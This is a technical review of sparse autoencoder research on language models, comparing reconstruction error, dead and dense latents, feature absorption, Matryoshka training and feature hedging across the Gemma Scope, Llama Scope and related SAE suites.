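Lieberum and colleagues plotted delta loss against L0 at seven layers of Gemma 2 2B, from layer 0 to layer 25, and at nine layers of Gemma 2 9B, from layer 0 to layer 41. They describe performance as consistent and smoothly varying through both models. But fairly large differences can look small in these plots, because the logarithmic axes cover a factor of 1,000 for the 2B model and 10,000 for the 9B model. Doubling the delta loss moves a curve by a tenth of the plot's height or less. For base-model activations, their FVU plots cover one middle layer each of the 2B and 9B models and layers 10, 22 and 34 of the 27B model, so they don't show whether reconstruction itself gets harder towards either end of the two smaller models.

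He and colleagues plotted L0, explained variance and delta loss for their whole suite, and examined the residual stream more closely at layers 7, 15 and 23. At those three layers, TopK SAEs with an L0 of about 50 matched or beat ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and an L0 of about 150. The advantage of TopK therefore held from early to late layers, though the three layers may not have reached the same error. The text gives a numerical delta loss only for layer 15, where the SAE with 131,072 latents raised the loss by 0.162.

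Neither paper tabulates its results by layer. A smaller experiment from the same year does give numbers for early, middle and late layers. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained separate TopK SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, each with 32,768 latents and k = 32:

| Layer | FVU | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.067 | 0.182 |
| 1 | 0.101 | 0.254 |
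| 2 | 0.102 | 0.542 |
| 3 | 0.091 | 0.499 |
| 4 | 0.136 | 0.369 |

Only the layer changes here, and FVU roughly doubles between layer 0 and layer 4. Layers 1 and 2 have almost the same FVU, but delta loss is more than twice as high at layer 2. Layer 4 has the highest FVU of the five but a lower delta loss than layers 2 and 3. Choosing k to equalise FVU across these layers would therefore not equalise delta loss. Lawson and colleagues left out layer 5, the last, because they expected its activations, which represent only the model's next-token prediction, to have a significantly different structure.

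They also applied each SAE to layers it had not been trained on. The layer 0 SAE had an FVU of 0.380 at layer 1 and 0.676 at layer 4. The layer 4 SAE had an FVU of 0.865 at layer 0, not much better than always predicting the mean. They standardised the activations before encoding them, so differences in activation size between layers don't explain these errors. Even the next layer needs a noticeably different dictionary, at least in this small model.

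### Results by site

In Gemma Scope, residual-stream SAEs had the highest (worst) delta loss, but in Llama Scope they generally did better than SAEs at other sites on all measures, including delta loss. He et al. conjecture that several layers build some features together, so each attention or MLP output contains only a small fraction of those features, and that these fragments act as noise in training.

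Lieberum and colleagues had explained the opposite result by the same fact, that each sublayer's contribution is small. Both effects could be real, with their relative strength differing between models. The sites also differ in detail. Gemma 2 normalises the outputs of its attention and MLP blocks before adding them to the residual stream, and Gemma Scope reads the MLP output after this normalisation but the attention output before it. Neither group ran an experiment that distinguishes between these explanations.

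Token position also affects reconstruction error differently at each site. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the error at the attention site levels off after about 100 tokens. At the MLP output it peaks around the tenth token and then declines slightly, while in the residual stream it keeps rising and flattens more slowly. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that attention is most useful when the context is long, whereas much of the MLPs' computation involves short runs of neighbouring tokens. They found similar curves at other layers, widths and sparsity levels.

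Transcoder results also differed between models. Earlier work on GPT-2 small had found that transcoders increased the model's loss less than MLP-output SAEs did at the same L0, but Lieberum and colleagues found the opposite on Gemma 2 2B. They suggested several possible reasons, including Gemma's different type of MLP, JumpReLU helping SAEs more than transcoders, other differences in training, and errors in one of the implementations.

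### The effect of width

He and colleagues found across their suite that wider SAEs reconstruct better at the same L0. Lieberum and colleagues found the same and studied it in more detail at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where they trained residual-stream SAEs at every power of two from 16,384 to 524,288 latents. As the width grew, most latents fired less often, but a cluster of very dense latents remained at every width.

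The token budgets of the Gemma Scope SAEs make it harder to tell how much width can help. Every SAE in this series with at least 32,768 latents was trained on 8 billion tokens, but an SAE 16 times as wide needs about five to six times as many tokens to converge, according to a rule Gao and colleagues fitted on other models. The learning rate also stayed the same, although Gao and colleagues found that the highest workable rate falls as width grows. Their rules came from TopK SAEs and may not hold exactly for JumpReLU, but some of the widest Gemma Scope SAEs may have finished training with a higher error than they could have reached.

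He and colleagues also asked whether wider SAEs learn new features. They picked one latent at layer 15 that fired on text about events harmful to humanity, and compared its nearest neighbours in the narrow and wide SAEs. The wide SAE had a latent that fired only on Brexit, while the closest match in the narrower SAEs was a latent for historical movements in general. They concluded that wider SAEs can learn entirely new features, not just frequent combinations of old ones.

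Feature splitting could also explain the example, since a general latent for historical movements may have been replaced by several specific ones. The example comes from one neighbourhood at one layer, so it can't show how often increasing width adds new features, or whether how often this happens changes with depth. Later researchers used these suites to measure absorption directly.

### Dead latents without a count

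Neither paper gives a count of dead latents for each layer, and Lieberum and colleagues give no count at all. Their density histograms cover the series of widths at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and use about 20 million tokens. They describe no resampling or auxiliary loss in training, though they did start each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction.

Llama Scope also used this initialisation and left out AuxK, because dead latents were "rarely an issue" in its SAEs. The paper gives a rule of thumb instead of counts of dead latents. About 10% of latents may fail to fire in 100,000 tokens, and perhaps more in wider SAEs. This figure was a guide for training, not a measurement of any particular layer.

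A window of 100,000 tokens is also a hundred times shorter than the 10 million tokens that Gao and colleagues used. A latent that fires on one token in a million has about a 90% chance of looking inactive in the shorter window, but would fire about ten times in the longer one. He and colleagues acknowledge that some of the permitted 10% could be latents that work properly but rarely fire.

Their other rule was that fewer than 2% of a dictionary's latents should fire on more than 10% of tokens. With an L0 of 50, a dictionary of either width always passes. The densities of all its latents add up to 50, so fewer than 500 of them can exceed 10%, and 500 is 1.5% of the narrower dictionary. A badly trained ReLU SAE could still fail, because its L0 has no fixed limit.

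Without counts of dead latents, readers can't tell how much these latents contribute to differences in error between layers. The remark that dead latents were rarely a problem suggests that Llama Scope had no large failure, but the number of dead latents could still differ moderately between its layers.

### From base models to instruction-tuned models

Most of these SAEs were for base models, which have learned only to predict text. Developers then train a base model further to follow instructions and hold conversations. If the same SAEs still work on the resulting model, researchers don't need to train a second suite.

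To test this, Lieberum and colleagues trained additional SAEs on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B at layers 9, 20 and 31, with 16,384 and 131,072 latents. They used the same pretraining documents, wrapped in the markers Gemma uses for a user's request and the model's reply. They left out the tokens of the user marker, whose activations are much larger than the rest. They then had the instruction-tuned model write 1,024 responses and replaced its activations with reconstructions from either the base-model SAEs or the new ones.

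The base-model SAEs raised the loss almost as little as those trained on the instruction-tuned model, but the gap in FVU was wider. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features and adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token. An SAE that missed those new features would have a worse FVU but nearly the same delta loss. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it, because nobody checked which directions the base-model SAEs had missed.

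Inserting a base-model SAE sometimes even lowered the loss on the users' prompts, as opposed to the model's replies. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that the tuned model may have become worse at predicting what users write, because instruction tuning doesn't train it to do so. A low delta loss on such text is therefore weak evidence of a good dictionary. They also rescaled the tuned model's activations to the average size of the base model's, which lowered L0 but made the trade-off between L0 and error very slightly worse.

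He and colleagues ran a broader but less controlled test, applying all 64 of their residual-stream SAEs to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 conversations from a public dataset. Delta loss and L0 did not deteriorate significantly at any layer except layer 31, the last. At layer 15, the SAE with 131,072 latents raised the loss by 0.090 on the instruction-tuned model, compared with 0.162 on the base model.

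The text was different too, and He and colleagues suggest that the model's predictions on conversations are more robust to errors, so the lower figure doesn't show that the SAE fits the tuned model better. They trained no SAEs on the tuned model, so the result also doesn't show how much better a dedicated SAE would have done. The exception at layer 31 is still informative because the same SAE recipe and the same change of model caused trouble at none of the other depths. He and colleagues did not investigate why.

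SAEs trained on a base model don't always transfer to its chat version. Those from the first-generation Gemma 2B failed on the chat version, whose weights had moved unusually far from the base model's.

### One dictionary for all layers

Lawson and colleagues trained a single TopK SAE on the residual stream of all layers, instead of a separate SAE for each layer as in the suites. They treated the activation vector from each layer as a separate training example. They called it a multi-layer SAE, although the autoencoder itself has only one hidden layer. Training it takes about as much compute as training one SAE per layer on the same number of tokens. Researchers can then see directly whether the same latent fires at different depths, without having to match latents between separate dictionaries.

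Such an SAE needs FVU in its loss instead of raw squared error because residual activations grow with depth. Suppose activations at a late layer are ten times as long as at an early one, and the SAE misses the same fraction of the variance at both. The squared error at the late layer is then 100 times larger, so training would mostly reduce that layer's error. Dividing each layer's error by the variance of its activations gives both layers equal weight.

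Lawson and colleagues didn't apply this correction to the auxiliary loss for dead latents. They used AuxK in its usual form, based on raw error, so it still depended on the scale of each layer. For some of the widest dictionaries on Pythia-70M, they found that FVU at the last layer rose with the share of dead latents, and attributed this to the larger activations there. Their plot, which shows the dead share on a scale of 0 to 10%, can't show which layers lose latents, because a latent counts as alive if any layer activates it.

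Sharing a dictionary cost little accuracy on Pythia-70M. The multi-layer SAE's FVU was at most 0.02 higher than that of the separate SAEs at layers 0 to 4, and its delta loss was slightly lower at layers 0 and 1 and at most 0.10 higher elsewhere. Lawson and colleagues then used the same settings, an expansion factor of 64 and k = 32, on eight models. The table gives averages over layers:

| Model | FVU | Delta loss |
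|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.097 | 0.565 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.106 | 0.432 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.081 | 0.414 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.095 | 0.404 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.106 | 0.487 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.093 | 0.759 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.210 | 1.483 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.299 | 0.347 |

Results vary little with size among the Pythia models but a great deal between families. Gemma 2 2B has about twice the FVU of the Pythia models and by far the highest delta loss, even though Lawson and colleagues trained its SAE for 2.5 billion tokens instead of 1 billion because it was improving slowly. Llama 3.2 3B has the highest FVU and the lowest delta loss. The number of layers sharing the dictionary can't explain much of this, since Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers and Gemma 2 2B has 26. The same expansion factor and k evidently don't give the same quality in different families, but the cause can't be identified from a single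 run per model.

Lawson and colleagues measured how widely a latent spreads over layers by treating the layer number as a random variable, weighted by how strongly the latent fires at each layer. They compared its variance for all latents together, for one latent over many tokens, and for one latent on one token. A latent that fires at layer 1 on half its tokens and at layer 4 on the other half has a variance of 2.25 over many tokens and zero on any single token.

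Most latents behaved somewhat like this example. Over 10 million tokens, the average variance for one latent was 54 to 88% of the variance for all latents together, and the share broadly increased with model size. On a single token, a latent's variance was only about 1 to 10% of its variance over many tokens. A latent was often active at just one layer for a given token, and that layer differed from token to token. Lawson and colleagues had expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on in later ones.

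These percentages are shares of variance, not of latents. A latent that fires at layers 2, 3 and 4 has a lower variance than one that fires only at layers 0 and 5, even though it is active at more layers. When Lawson and colleagues counted the layers at which each latent fired on more than 10,000 of the 10 million tokens, they found no clear trend with model size. The finding that latents rarely stay active across layers seems better supported than the finding that larger models spread latent activity more widely across layers.

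Latents may be active at only a few layers on a single token because the model represents the same information in different directions at different depths. To test this, Lawson and colleagues applied a "tuned lens", a learned linear transformation that brings each layer's activations closer to the final layer's form. Latents then spread over somewhat more layers on a single token, but their spread over many tokens fell to 37–41% of the total on Pythia-70M. The overall pattern remained, so a simple change of directions between layers doesn't account for it.

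### Why the two suites resist direct comparison

The Gemma 2 9B residual-stream SAEs with 131,072 latents and Llama Scope's SAEs of the same width have similar expansion factors, 36.6 and 32, but differ in almost every other way. Gemma Scope learned a separate threshold for each latent and used 8 billion tokens at this width, while Llama Scope trained with TopK, added its threshold afterwards and doesn't report a token total. The training text also came from different sources, which affects more than the latents the SAEs learn. Lieberum and colleagues found that delta loss varied with the type of text, and was best on mathematics problems and worst on multilingual parliamentary proceedings.

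Normalisation also differs. Gemma Scope scales activations to a mean squared length of 1 and Llama Scope to a mean length of 64, so raw squared errors differ by a factor of roughly 4,000 even if the two SAEs are equally good.

The two papers also define reconstruction quality differently. He and colleagues divide the squared error by the squared length of the activation itself, without subtracting the mean as FVU does, and report one minus the result as explained variance. If m is the share of the average squared length that comes from the mean activation, and both ratios use averages over tokens, then:

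```
FVU = (1 − explained variance) / (1 − m)
```

If explained variance is 0.90 and m = 0.5, FVU is 0.20, twice the 0.10 given by subtracting 0.90 from 1. Since m can vary by layer, two Llama Scope layers with the same explained variance can have different FVUs.

Recomputing one error measure for both suites on the same text would remove that problem, and choosing Gemma Scope SAEs with an L0 near 50 would roughly match the sparsity. The learned weights would still reflect differences in training text, token count and activation function, so a difference between the suites could come from the language models or from the training recipes. Separating the two requires training new SAEs on both models with the same recipe.

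## Feature splitting and absorption across layers, widths and models, 2024 to 2026

Gemma Scope gave researchers hundreds of SAEs trained with the same recipe but with different layers, widths and L0s. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used them to study a problem that Bricken and colleagues had noticed in passing. Chanin and colleagues named it feature absorption and traced it to the pressure for sparsity.

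### How absorption lowers L0

Suppose a language model represents "starts with S" as a direction s and "is the word snake" as a direction n. Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular. The activation is s + n on "snake" and s on any other word that starts with S. An SAE with two latents can copy these activations perfectly in two ways:

| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 fires on | every S word | every S word except "snake" |
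| Latent 1's direction | s | s |
| Latent 2 fires on | "snake" | "snake" |
| Latent 2's direction | n | s + n |
| Active latents on "snake" | 2 | 1 |
| Active latents on other S words | 1 | 1 |

In a hypothetical sample of 10,000 tokens, 800 start with S and 20 of those are "snake". Without absorption, the "starts with S" and "snake" latents fire a total of 780 + 2 × 20 = 820 times, which contributes 0.082 to L0. With absorption, they fire 800 times and contribute 0.080. The reduction of 0.002 equals the frequency of "snake".

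The drawback is that latent 1 no longer means "starts with S". It now fires on 97.5% of S words, and someone who looked only at its strongest examples would not notice the exceptions. If 20 equally common S words each had a latent that kept latent 1 from firing on that word, latent 1 would fire on only half of all S words, and L0 would fall by 0.04.

Chanin and colleagues proved that an L1 penalty favours this outcome. Let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). Latent 1's encoder direction is s − δn, and latent 2's decoder direction is n + δs. On "snake", latent 1 has the value 1 − δ and latent 2 has the value 1, so the copy is:

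```
(1 − δ)s + (n + δs) = s + n
```

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, while the sum of the two latents' values falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises. In the proof, latent 2's direction can grow longer than 1. If training holds it at length 1, latent 2 needs the value √(1 + δ²), and absorption still lowers the sum, but only to about 1.41.

Other ways of enforcing sparsity also encourage absorption. With an L0 penalty, absorption lowers the penalty once latent 1 switches off completely. Under TopK, switching off a redundant latent makes room for another that reduces the error. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a small synthetic test of BatchTopK, a TopK variant that keeps the largest values across a whole batch, so each token has k active latents on average.

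An L1 SAE with four latents, trained on synthetic data with four features, recovered all four when the features occurred independently. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific feature's latent, even though it had a latent available for each.

Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the general feature varied, its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1.00 on an input with both the general and specific features at full strength, and did not fire when the general feature dropped to 0.75. A weaker form of absorption appeared even when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time.

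### How splitting differs

When a general latent splits, the resulting latents together still cover all its cases. At layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 105 has one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with an uppercase "L", and someone who wants to detect the letter can use both. Chanin and colleagues didn't consider this necessarily a problem, since both latents are easy to find and the finer distinction may be useful.

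In absorption, the general latent remains but fails to fire on some cases that its label covers. Latents for particular words fire instead, and nobody would think to include those in a detector for a letter. Measurements need to distinguish absorption from splitting, because a test that looks for a single "L" latent would count every lowercase "l" as a failure of the uppercase latent.

### The first-letter task

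Chanin and colleagues studied the first letter of a token because they could look up the correct answer for every token. They used vocabulary tokens containing only English letters, with an optional leading space. Each prompt gave a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple supervised classifier, on the residual stream at the new word.

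No Gemma Scope SAE had latents that matched the probes. At layer 3, an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 59 had a latent for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the model could spell that word. A latent for variants of "short" fired instead.

The "short" latent pointed only slightly along the probe's "starts with S" direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Setting it to zero affected the model's ability to name the letter far more than setting any other latent to zero. The effect was no longer significant after Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the latent, so the "short" latent had taken over the letter information that the model used.

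They turned this case into a measure, the absorption rate:

1. Find the main latents for a letter. Start with the single best latent and add more as long as each addition raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This treats split latents as one group.
2. Collect the test tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires.
3. For each of these tokens, estimate how much setting each active latent to zero would lower the model's score for the correct letter relative to the average of the other letters.
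4. Count a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
5. Divide the number of cases by the number of tokens that the probe classified correctly.

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples and report that a range of values around each would work about equally well. They consider the rate a conservative estimate because it misses cases where the main latent fires weakly or where several latents share the absorbed direction.

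### Width, sparsity and layer in Gemma Scope

Across the SAEs with 16,384 and 65,536 latents, absorption was more common in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. The toy example suggests that width matters because an SAE can absorb "starts with S" into a "snake" latent only if it has such a latent, and a wider SAE has room for more of them. It also suggests that L0 matters because saving an activation is more valuable when L0 is lower. Splitting also became more frequent as L0 fell. The rates varied widely by letter.

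Chanin and colleagues saw no obvious pattern by layer, but this evidence is weaker than the result for width because each layer's average combines SAEs with different L0s. Gemma Scope set the sparsity coefficient λ rather than L0 itself, so the mix of L0s may differ between layers, which could hide a moderate effect of depth.

The measure also covers only layers 0 to 17 of the 26 in Gemma 2 2B. At around layer 18, attention copies the letter from the word's position to the position where the model will answer. After that, changing a latent at the word has little effect on the answer, so step 3 can't detect absorption even if it has occurred. The absence of a pattern therefore applies only to the first 18 layers. Chanin and colleagues believe absorption continues in the last eight.

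Absorption also occurred in L1 SAEs trained on the early layers of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, and in TopK SAEs trained on the Llama model. So the problem isn't limited to Gemma or to JumpReLU, but the small number of SAEs gives little basis for ranking the models.

### SAEBench: more widths and a measure for every layer

Karvonen and colleagues replaced the test of causal effect with a measure that works at any layer. For each token that the probe classifies correctly, they measure how much of the probe's direction comes from the main latents and how much from others. If the main latents supply 0.6 and other latents 0.4, the token's absorption score is 0.4. This captures partial and shared absorption, which the first measure missed. But with the settings they used, any other active latent that points even slightly along the probe's direction can count, so the score may include overlap unrelated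 to absorption.

They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They also tested whether the SAEs kept different concepts in separate latents, using two measures:

- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR).** Train a classifier on biographies in which profession and gender always go together, delete the latents most associated with gender, and see how far the classifier recovers on balanced data. Karvonen and colleagues ran the same kind of test on product reviews, with sentiment as the misleading signal.
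- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP).** Delete the latents most associated with one class and check that only the classifier for that class gets worse.

On Gemma, wider SAEs reconstructed activations better, and their latents were easier for a language model to describe. But absorption got worse with width for every type of SAE, if only slightly for the Matryoshka type, and SCR got worse for most types. The decline in SCR persisted when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of deleted latents from 5 to 500, which suggests it wasn't just because deleting 20 latents removes a smaller share of a wider dictionary.

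Their evaluation of Gemma Scope extends the result to about a million latents and to later layers. They tested layers 5, 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. In both models, absorption, SCR and TPP worsened as width increased. The first measure can't be used at layer 19, so this evaluation adds some evidence about absorption in the later part of the 2B model, though only at one layer.

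Training time may account for part of the width effect in the SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained themselves. They trained each one on 500 million tokens, but wider SAEs need more tokens to converge, so the wide ones may have been less fully trained. However, absorption is probably not just a sign of unfinished training, because according to the proof, it has a lower loss than the clean solution.

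A higher L0 reduced absorption and improved TPP but made latents harder to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues found no L0 that was best for every purpose and suggested 50 to 150 as a compromise. That range comes from one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

Reconstruction followed the same trends in both models, but Pythia-160M showed substantially different patterns on absorption, SCR, TPP and sparse probing (how well one or a few latents identify a labelled concept). Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to Pythia-160M's weaker grasp of spelling, professions and similar concepts. If the model barely represents a word's first letter, a test based on first letters is weak evidence about the SAE. Differences in absorption scores between models can therefore come from the models' abilities as well as from how SAEs train on them.

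### Matryoshka training

A narrow SAE absorbs less but also reconstructs less. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, combined narrow and wide dictionaries in one SAE. They put the latents in a fixed order and trained the first m of them to reconstruct the activation on their own, for several values of m:

```
loss = Σ over m of ‖x − x̂_m‖²
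```

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents only. If the sizes are 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768, for example, the first 128 latents contribute to all five reconstructions and the last 24,576 to only one. This encourages the early latents to cover common, general features and leaves the details to later ones. Bussmann and colleagues tried both fixed sizes and sizes drawn at random for each batch.

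To see why this reduces absorption, suppose the S latent is among the first 128 and the "snake" latent comes later. On "snake", the smallest dictionary can reconstruct s but not n, so its squared error is 1. If the S latent does not fire because the "snake" latent has absorbed its direction, the smallest dictionary reconstructs neither, and its error is 2. Absorption would not have raised the loss in an ordinary SAE, but here it does so at every level that includes the S latent but not the "snake" latent. If both latents enter at the same level, no level includes one without the other, so absorption no longer raises the loss.

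Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of eight measures, including absorption, SCR and TPP, at L0s between about 40 and 200. Most types of SAE got worse at SCR as they grew wider, while Matryoshka SAEs generally got better. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at the same L0. Their advantage often disappeared above an L0 of 200, and their advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M.

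### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) replied that when an SAE is too narrow to give each feature its own latent, and the features are correlated, one latent mixes several of them. They call this feature hedging and argue that Matryoshka SAEs inherit the problem from narrow dictionaries.

Suppose the SAE in the two-direction example has only one latent, which uses the same direction for encoding and decoding, and that 30% of inputs are s and 10% are s + n. A latent that points exactly along s reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses n in the second, for an average squared error of 0.100. The best direction, about 0.96s + 0.29n, lowers the error to 0.070. It adds a little "snake" to every S word because this improves the reconstruction of "snake" by more than it harms the others.

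| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the pressure | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Latents available | One for each feature | Too few |
| Relation between features | One implies the other, or nearly so | Any correlation |
| Effect on the general latent | Fails to fire on specific cases | Mixes in the specific feature |
| Effect of greater width | Worse | Better |

Raising the L1 penalty can prevent hedging when two features are only weakly and positively correlated. It doesn't help when one feature implies the other, because the mixed latent fires no more often than the clean one would. It also doesn't help when the features tend to exclude each other. The latent then mixes in a negative amount of the missing feature.

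To measure hedging in language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 new latents to a copy of it, and trained both versions on another 250 million. If an old latent had mixed in a feature that now has its own latent, its decoder direction should shift along the new latent's direction. They measured this shift and subtracted the shift along random directions. They also added a single latent to one SAE, and it came to fire on links to CSS files, which control how web pages look. The old latent that lost the most along the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute often used in such links.

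Tests of hedging covered SAE widths from 128 to 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with Llama 3.2 1B as a check. Hedging was far greater at 4,096 latents and below, and it never reached zero. Part of the decline with width may come from the measure, which averages over all the latents present before 64 new ones are added. The additions would move that average less in a wide SAE, even if each one corrected the same number of old latents. L0 had a minor effect, mainly at very low values with BatchTopK, and layer did not appear to have a large effect.

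Nesting dictionaries in a Matryoshka SAE reduces absorption but increases hedging, because the small inner dictionaries are narrow SAEs. Absorption subtracts some of the specific feature from the general latent's encoder, while hedging adds some. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso therefore gave each level of the loss its own weight so that the two effects could partly cancel.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a Matryoshka SAE with five levels, each given 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, beat ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on TPP, sparse probing and splitting, and still did well on absorption. The smallest level had about 0.32 of the largest one's weight. SCR was better when the inner levels had more weight, which remained unexplained because SCR and TPP are meant to measure the same thing. A single weight per level can't always balance every feature.

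Apart from the concern about hedging, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful features will reappear in another training run or at another sparsity level.

### A test with known features

Nobody knows all the true features in a language model, so researchers must infer absorption and hedging from a few labelled concepts. *SynthSAEBench* avoids this by generating activations from known features. It places 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can occur only if its parent does. Features are also weakly correlated more generally, and an average of 34 are active on each input.

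The benchmark's SAEs have 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, so they meet the conditions for both faults. The Matryoshka SAEs also include inner dictionaries of 128, 512 and 2,048 latents, where hedging should be worst. Their latents still came closest to the true features, both in direction and in when they fired. Their F1 score peaked at about 0.88, although they explained less of the variance than most other SAE types. The same ranking held when the trees were twice as deep.

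These results support the claim that nesting improves latents despite worse reconstruction, but they don't show that less absorption is the reason, because the benchmark has no absorption score. They also suggest that any harm from extra hedging in the inner dictionaries is smaller than the benefit of nesting, at least at this width and with these trees.

The evidence for hedging comes from varying the strength of the correlations between features. As the correlations grew stronger, most SAEs explained more of the variance but their F1 scores fell slightly, as expected if latents mix correlated features to improve reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs did not explain more of the variance, apparently because many of their latents died. The effect was small, possibly because the trees and the overlap between feature directions mattered more. The main comparison used a single width, so it doesn't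 test the prediction that hedging increases as SAEs get narrower.

Supervised probes on the same activations reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was present in a linear form even though the SAEs failed to separate it cleanly. Poor SAE latents are often attributed to the language model's features not being linear directions, but that can't explain the failure here. In real models, some features could be nonlinear and SAEs could also fail to separate the linear ones.

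### What changes with depth

Synthetic data has no layers, so the evidence on depth has to come from the language models. That evidence mostly shows no clear effect of depth on absorption. Width and L0 had clear effects, but the layer averages in Gemma Scope showed no obvious trend up to layer 17. Karvonen and colleagues report substantial variation between layers, but they highlight unlearning and sparse probing as examples, not absorption.

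The unlearning evaluation tests whether suppressing selected latents makes a model fail questions about dangerous biology while leaving other knowledge intact. Unlearning worked best at earlier layers, and scores were near zero at layer 19 of the 2B model and layer 31 of the 9B model, regardless of width. Sparse probing scores rose at later layers. Width does not explain either trend, because the same widths were available at each layer tested.

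Both could reflect the language model more than the SAE. The relevant information may have moved elsewhere before a late-layer latent is suppressed, as it did in the first-letter task. Some concepts may also be easier to read from later activations with any method. Researchers would need to compare each layer's SAE with a supervised method at the same layer to separate these explanations.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues compared first-letter latents across the layers of Gemma 2 2B and found one sign that depth matters. The main latents had their best average F1 scores at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. They warn against treating either range as optimal, because the best L0 also differed by letter and was lowest for rare letters such as Z. Still, the same L0 can evidently balance precision and recall differently at different depths, even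 for the same concept in the same model.

They trained their Llama and Qwen SAEs with the same sparsity coefficient at every layer, but L0 ranged from 27 to 110 across the early layers of Llama 3.2 1B and from 25 to 50 across those of Qwen2 0.5B. Lower L0 increases absorption, so absorption could differ between layers even if depth had no effect. A fair test of depth would match L0 and width at every layer and repeat the training several times, because *SynthSAEBench* finds that SCR, TPP and sparse probing scores vary considerably between runs.

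## Dense latents: training artefacts or real signals, 2025

Dense latents fire on 10% to 50% of tokens, often for no obvious reason. This is the opposite concern to absorption, which makes a latent fire less often than its label suggests.

By 2025 researchers had two explanations for dense latents. The first is that they are by-products of training. Training rewards low error and low average activity, and a few latents that fire often may be an efficient way to lower the error. If so, a better loss should get rid of them. The second is that a language model represents some things on most tokens, such as how far into a sentence the token is, so an accurate dictionary needs some latents that fire often. Penalising them would then make the dictionary look cleaner but describe the model less accurately.

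### Which SAEs have dense latents

The L0 penalty does not specifically discourage dense latents, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain in a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind. If p_i is the density of latent i in a batch, the average penalty is λ times the sum of all the p_i. One latent that fires on 40% of tokens therefore adds as much to the penalty as 400 latents that each fire on 0.1%. The same argument applies to TopK, which fixes the sum at k.

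An L1 penalty depends on how strongly a latent fires as well as how often, so it penalises strong dense latents more than weak ones. This could explain why Gated SAEs tend to have fewer latents that fire more than 10% of the time than JumpReLU or TopK SAEs. A Gated SAE computes whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires, and its L1 penalty applies to the first computation. In the comments on *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, a reader asked whether dense latents came from the JumpReLU function or from the L0 penalty. The team guessed that going back to L1 would remove them, but had not checked. This guess fits Anthropic's experience in early 2024, when dense latents multiplied after Anthropic replaced L1 with a penalty that levels off for large values.

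The large suites add limited evidence. Llama Scope plots firing frequencies for its narrower SAEs at layers 7, 15 and 23, and notes that the distribution shifts towards lower frequencies in wider SAEs. Some shift is inevitable, because k stays at 50 while the number of latents quadruples, which lowers the average density from 0.15% to 0.04%. The paper's 2% ceiling on dense latents was a training target, so it doesn't show how many dense latents the SAEs have.

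Gemma Scope's range of widths is more informative because the dense cluster remained at every width. If dense latents were only coarse versions of more specific features, one might expect a dictionary 32 times as wide to split them.

### Pairs of latents with opposite directions

Sun and colleagues made the most detailed case that dense latents reflect real signals. They mainly studied the Gemma Scope residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, using one SAE with 16,384 latents at each layer. For some tests they also trained TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 small.

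They found that most dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. To measure this, they compared each latent i with every other latent j:

```
s_i = max over j of  cos(enc_i, enc_j) · cos(dec_i, dec_j)
```

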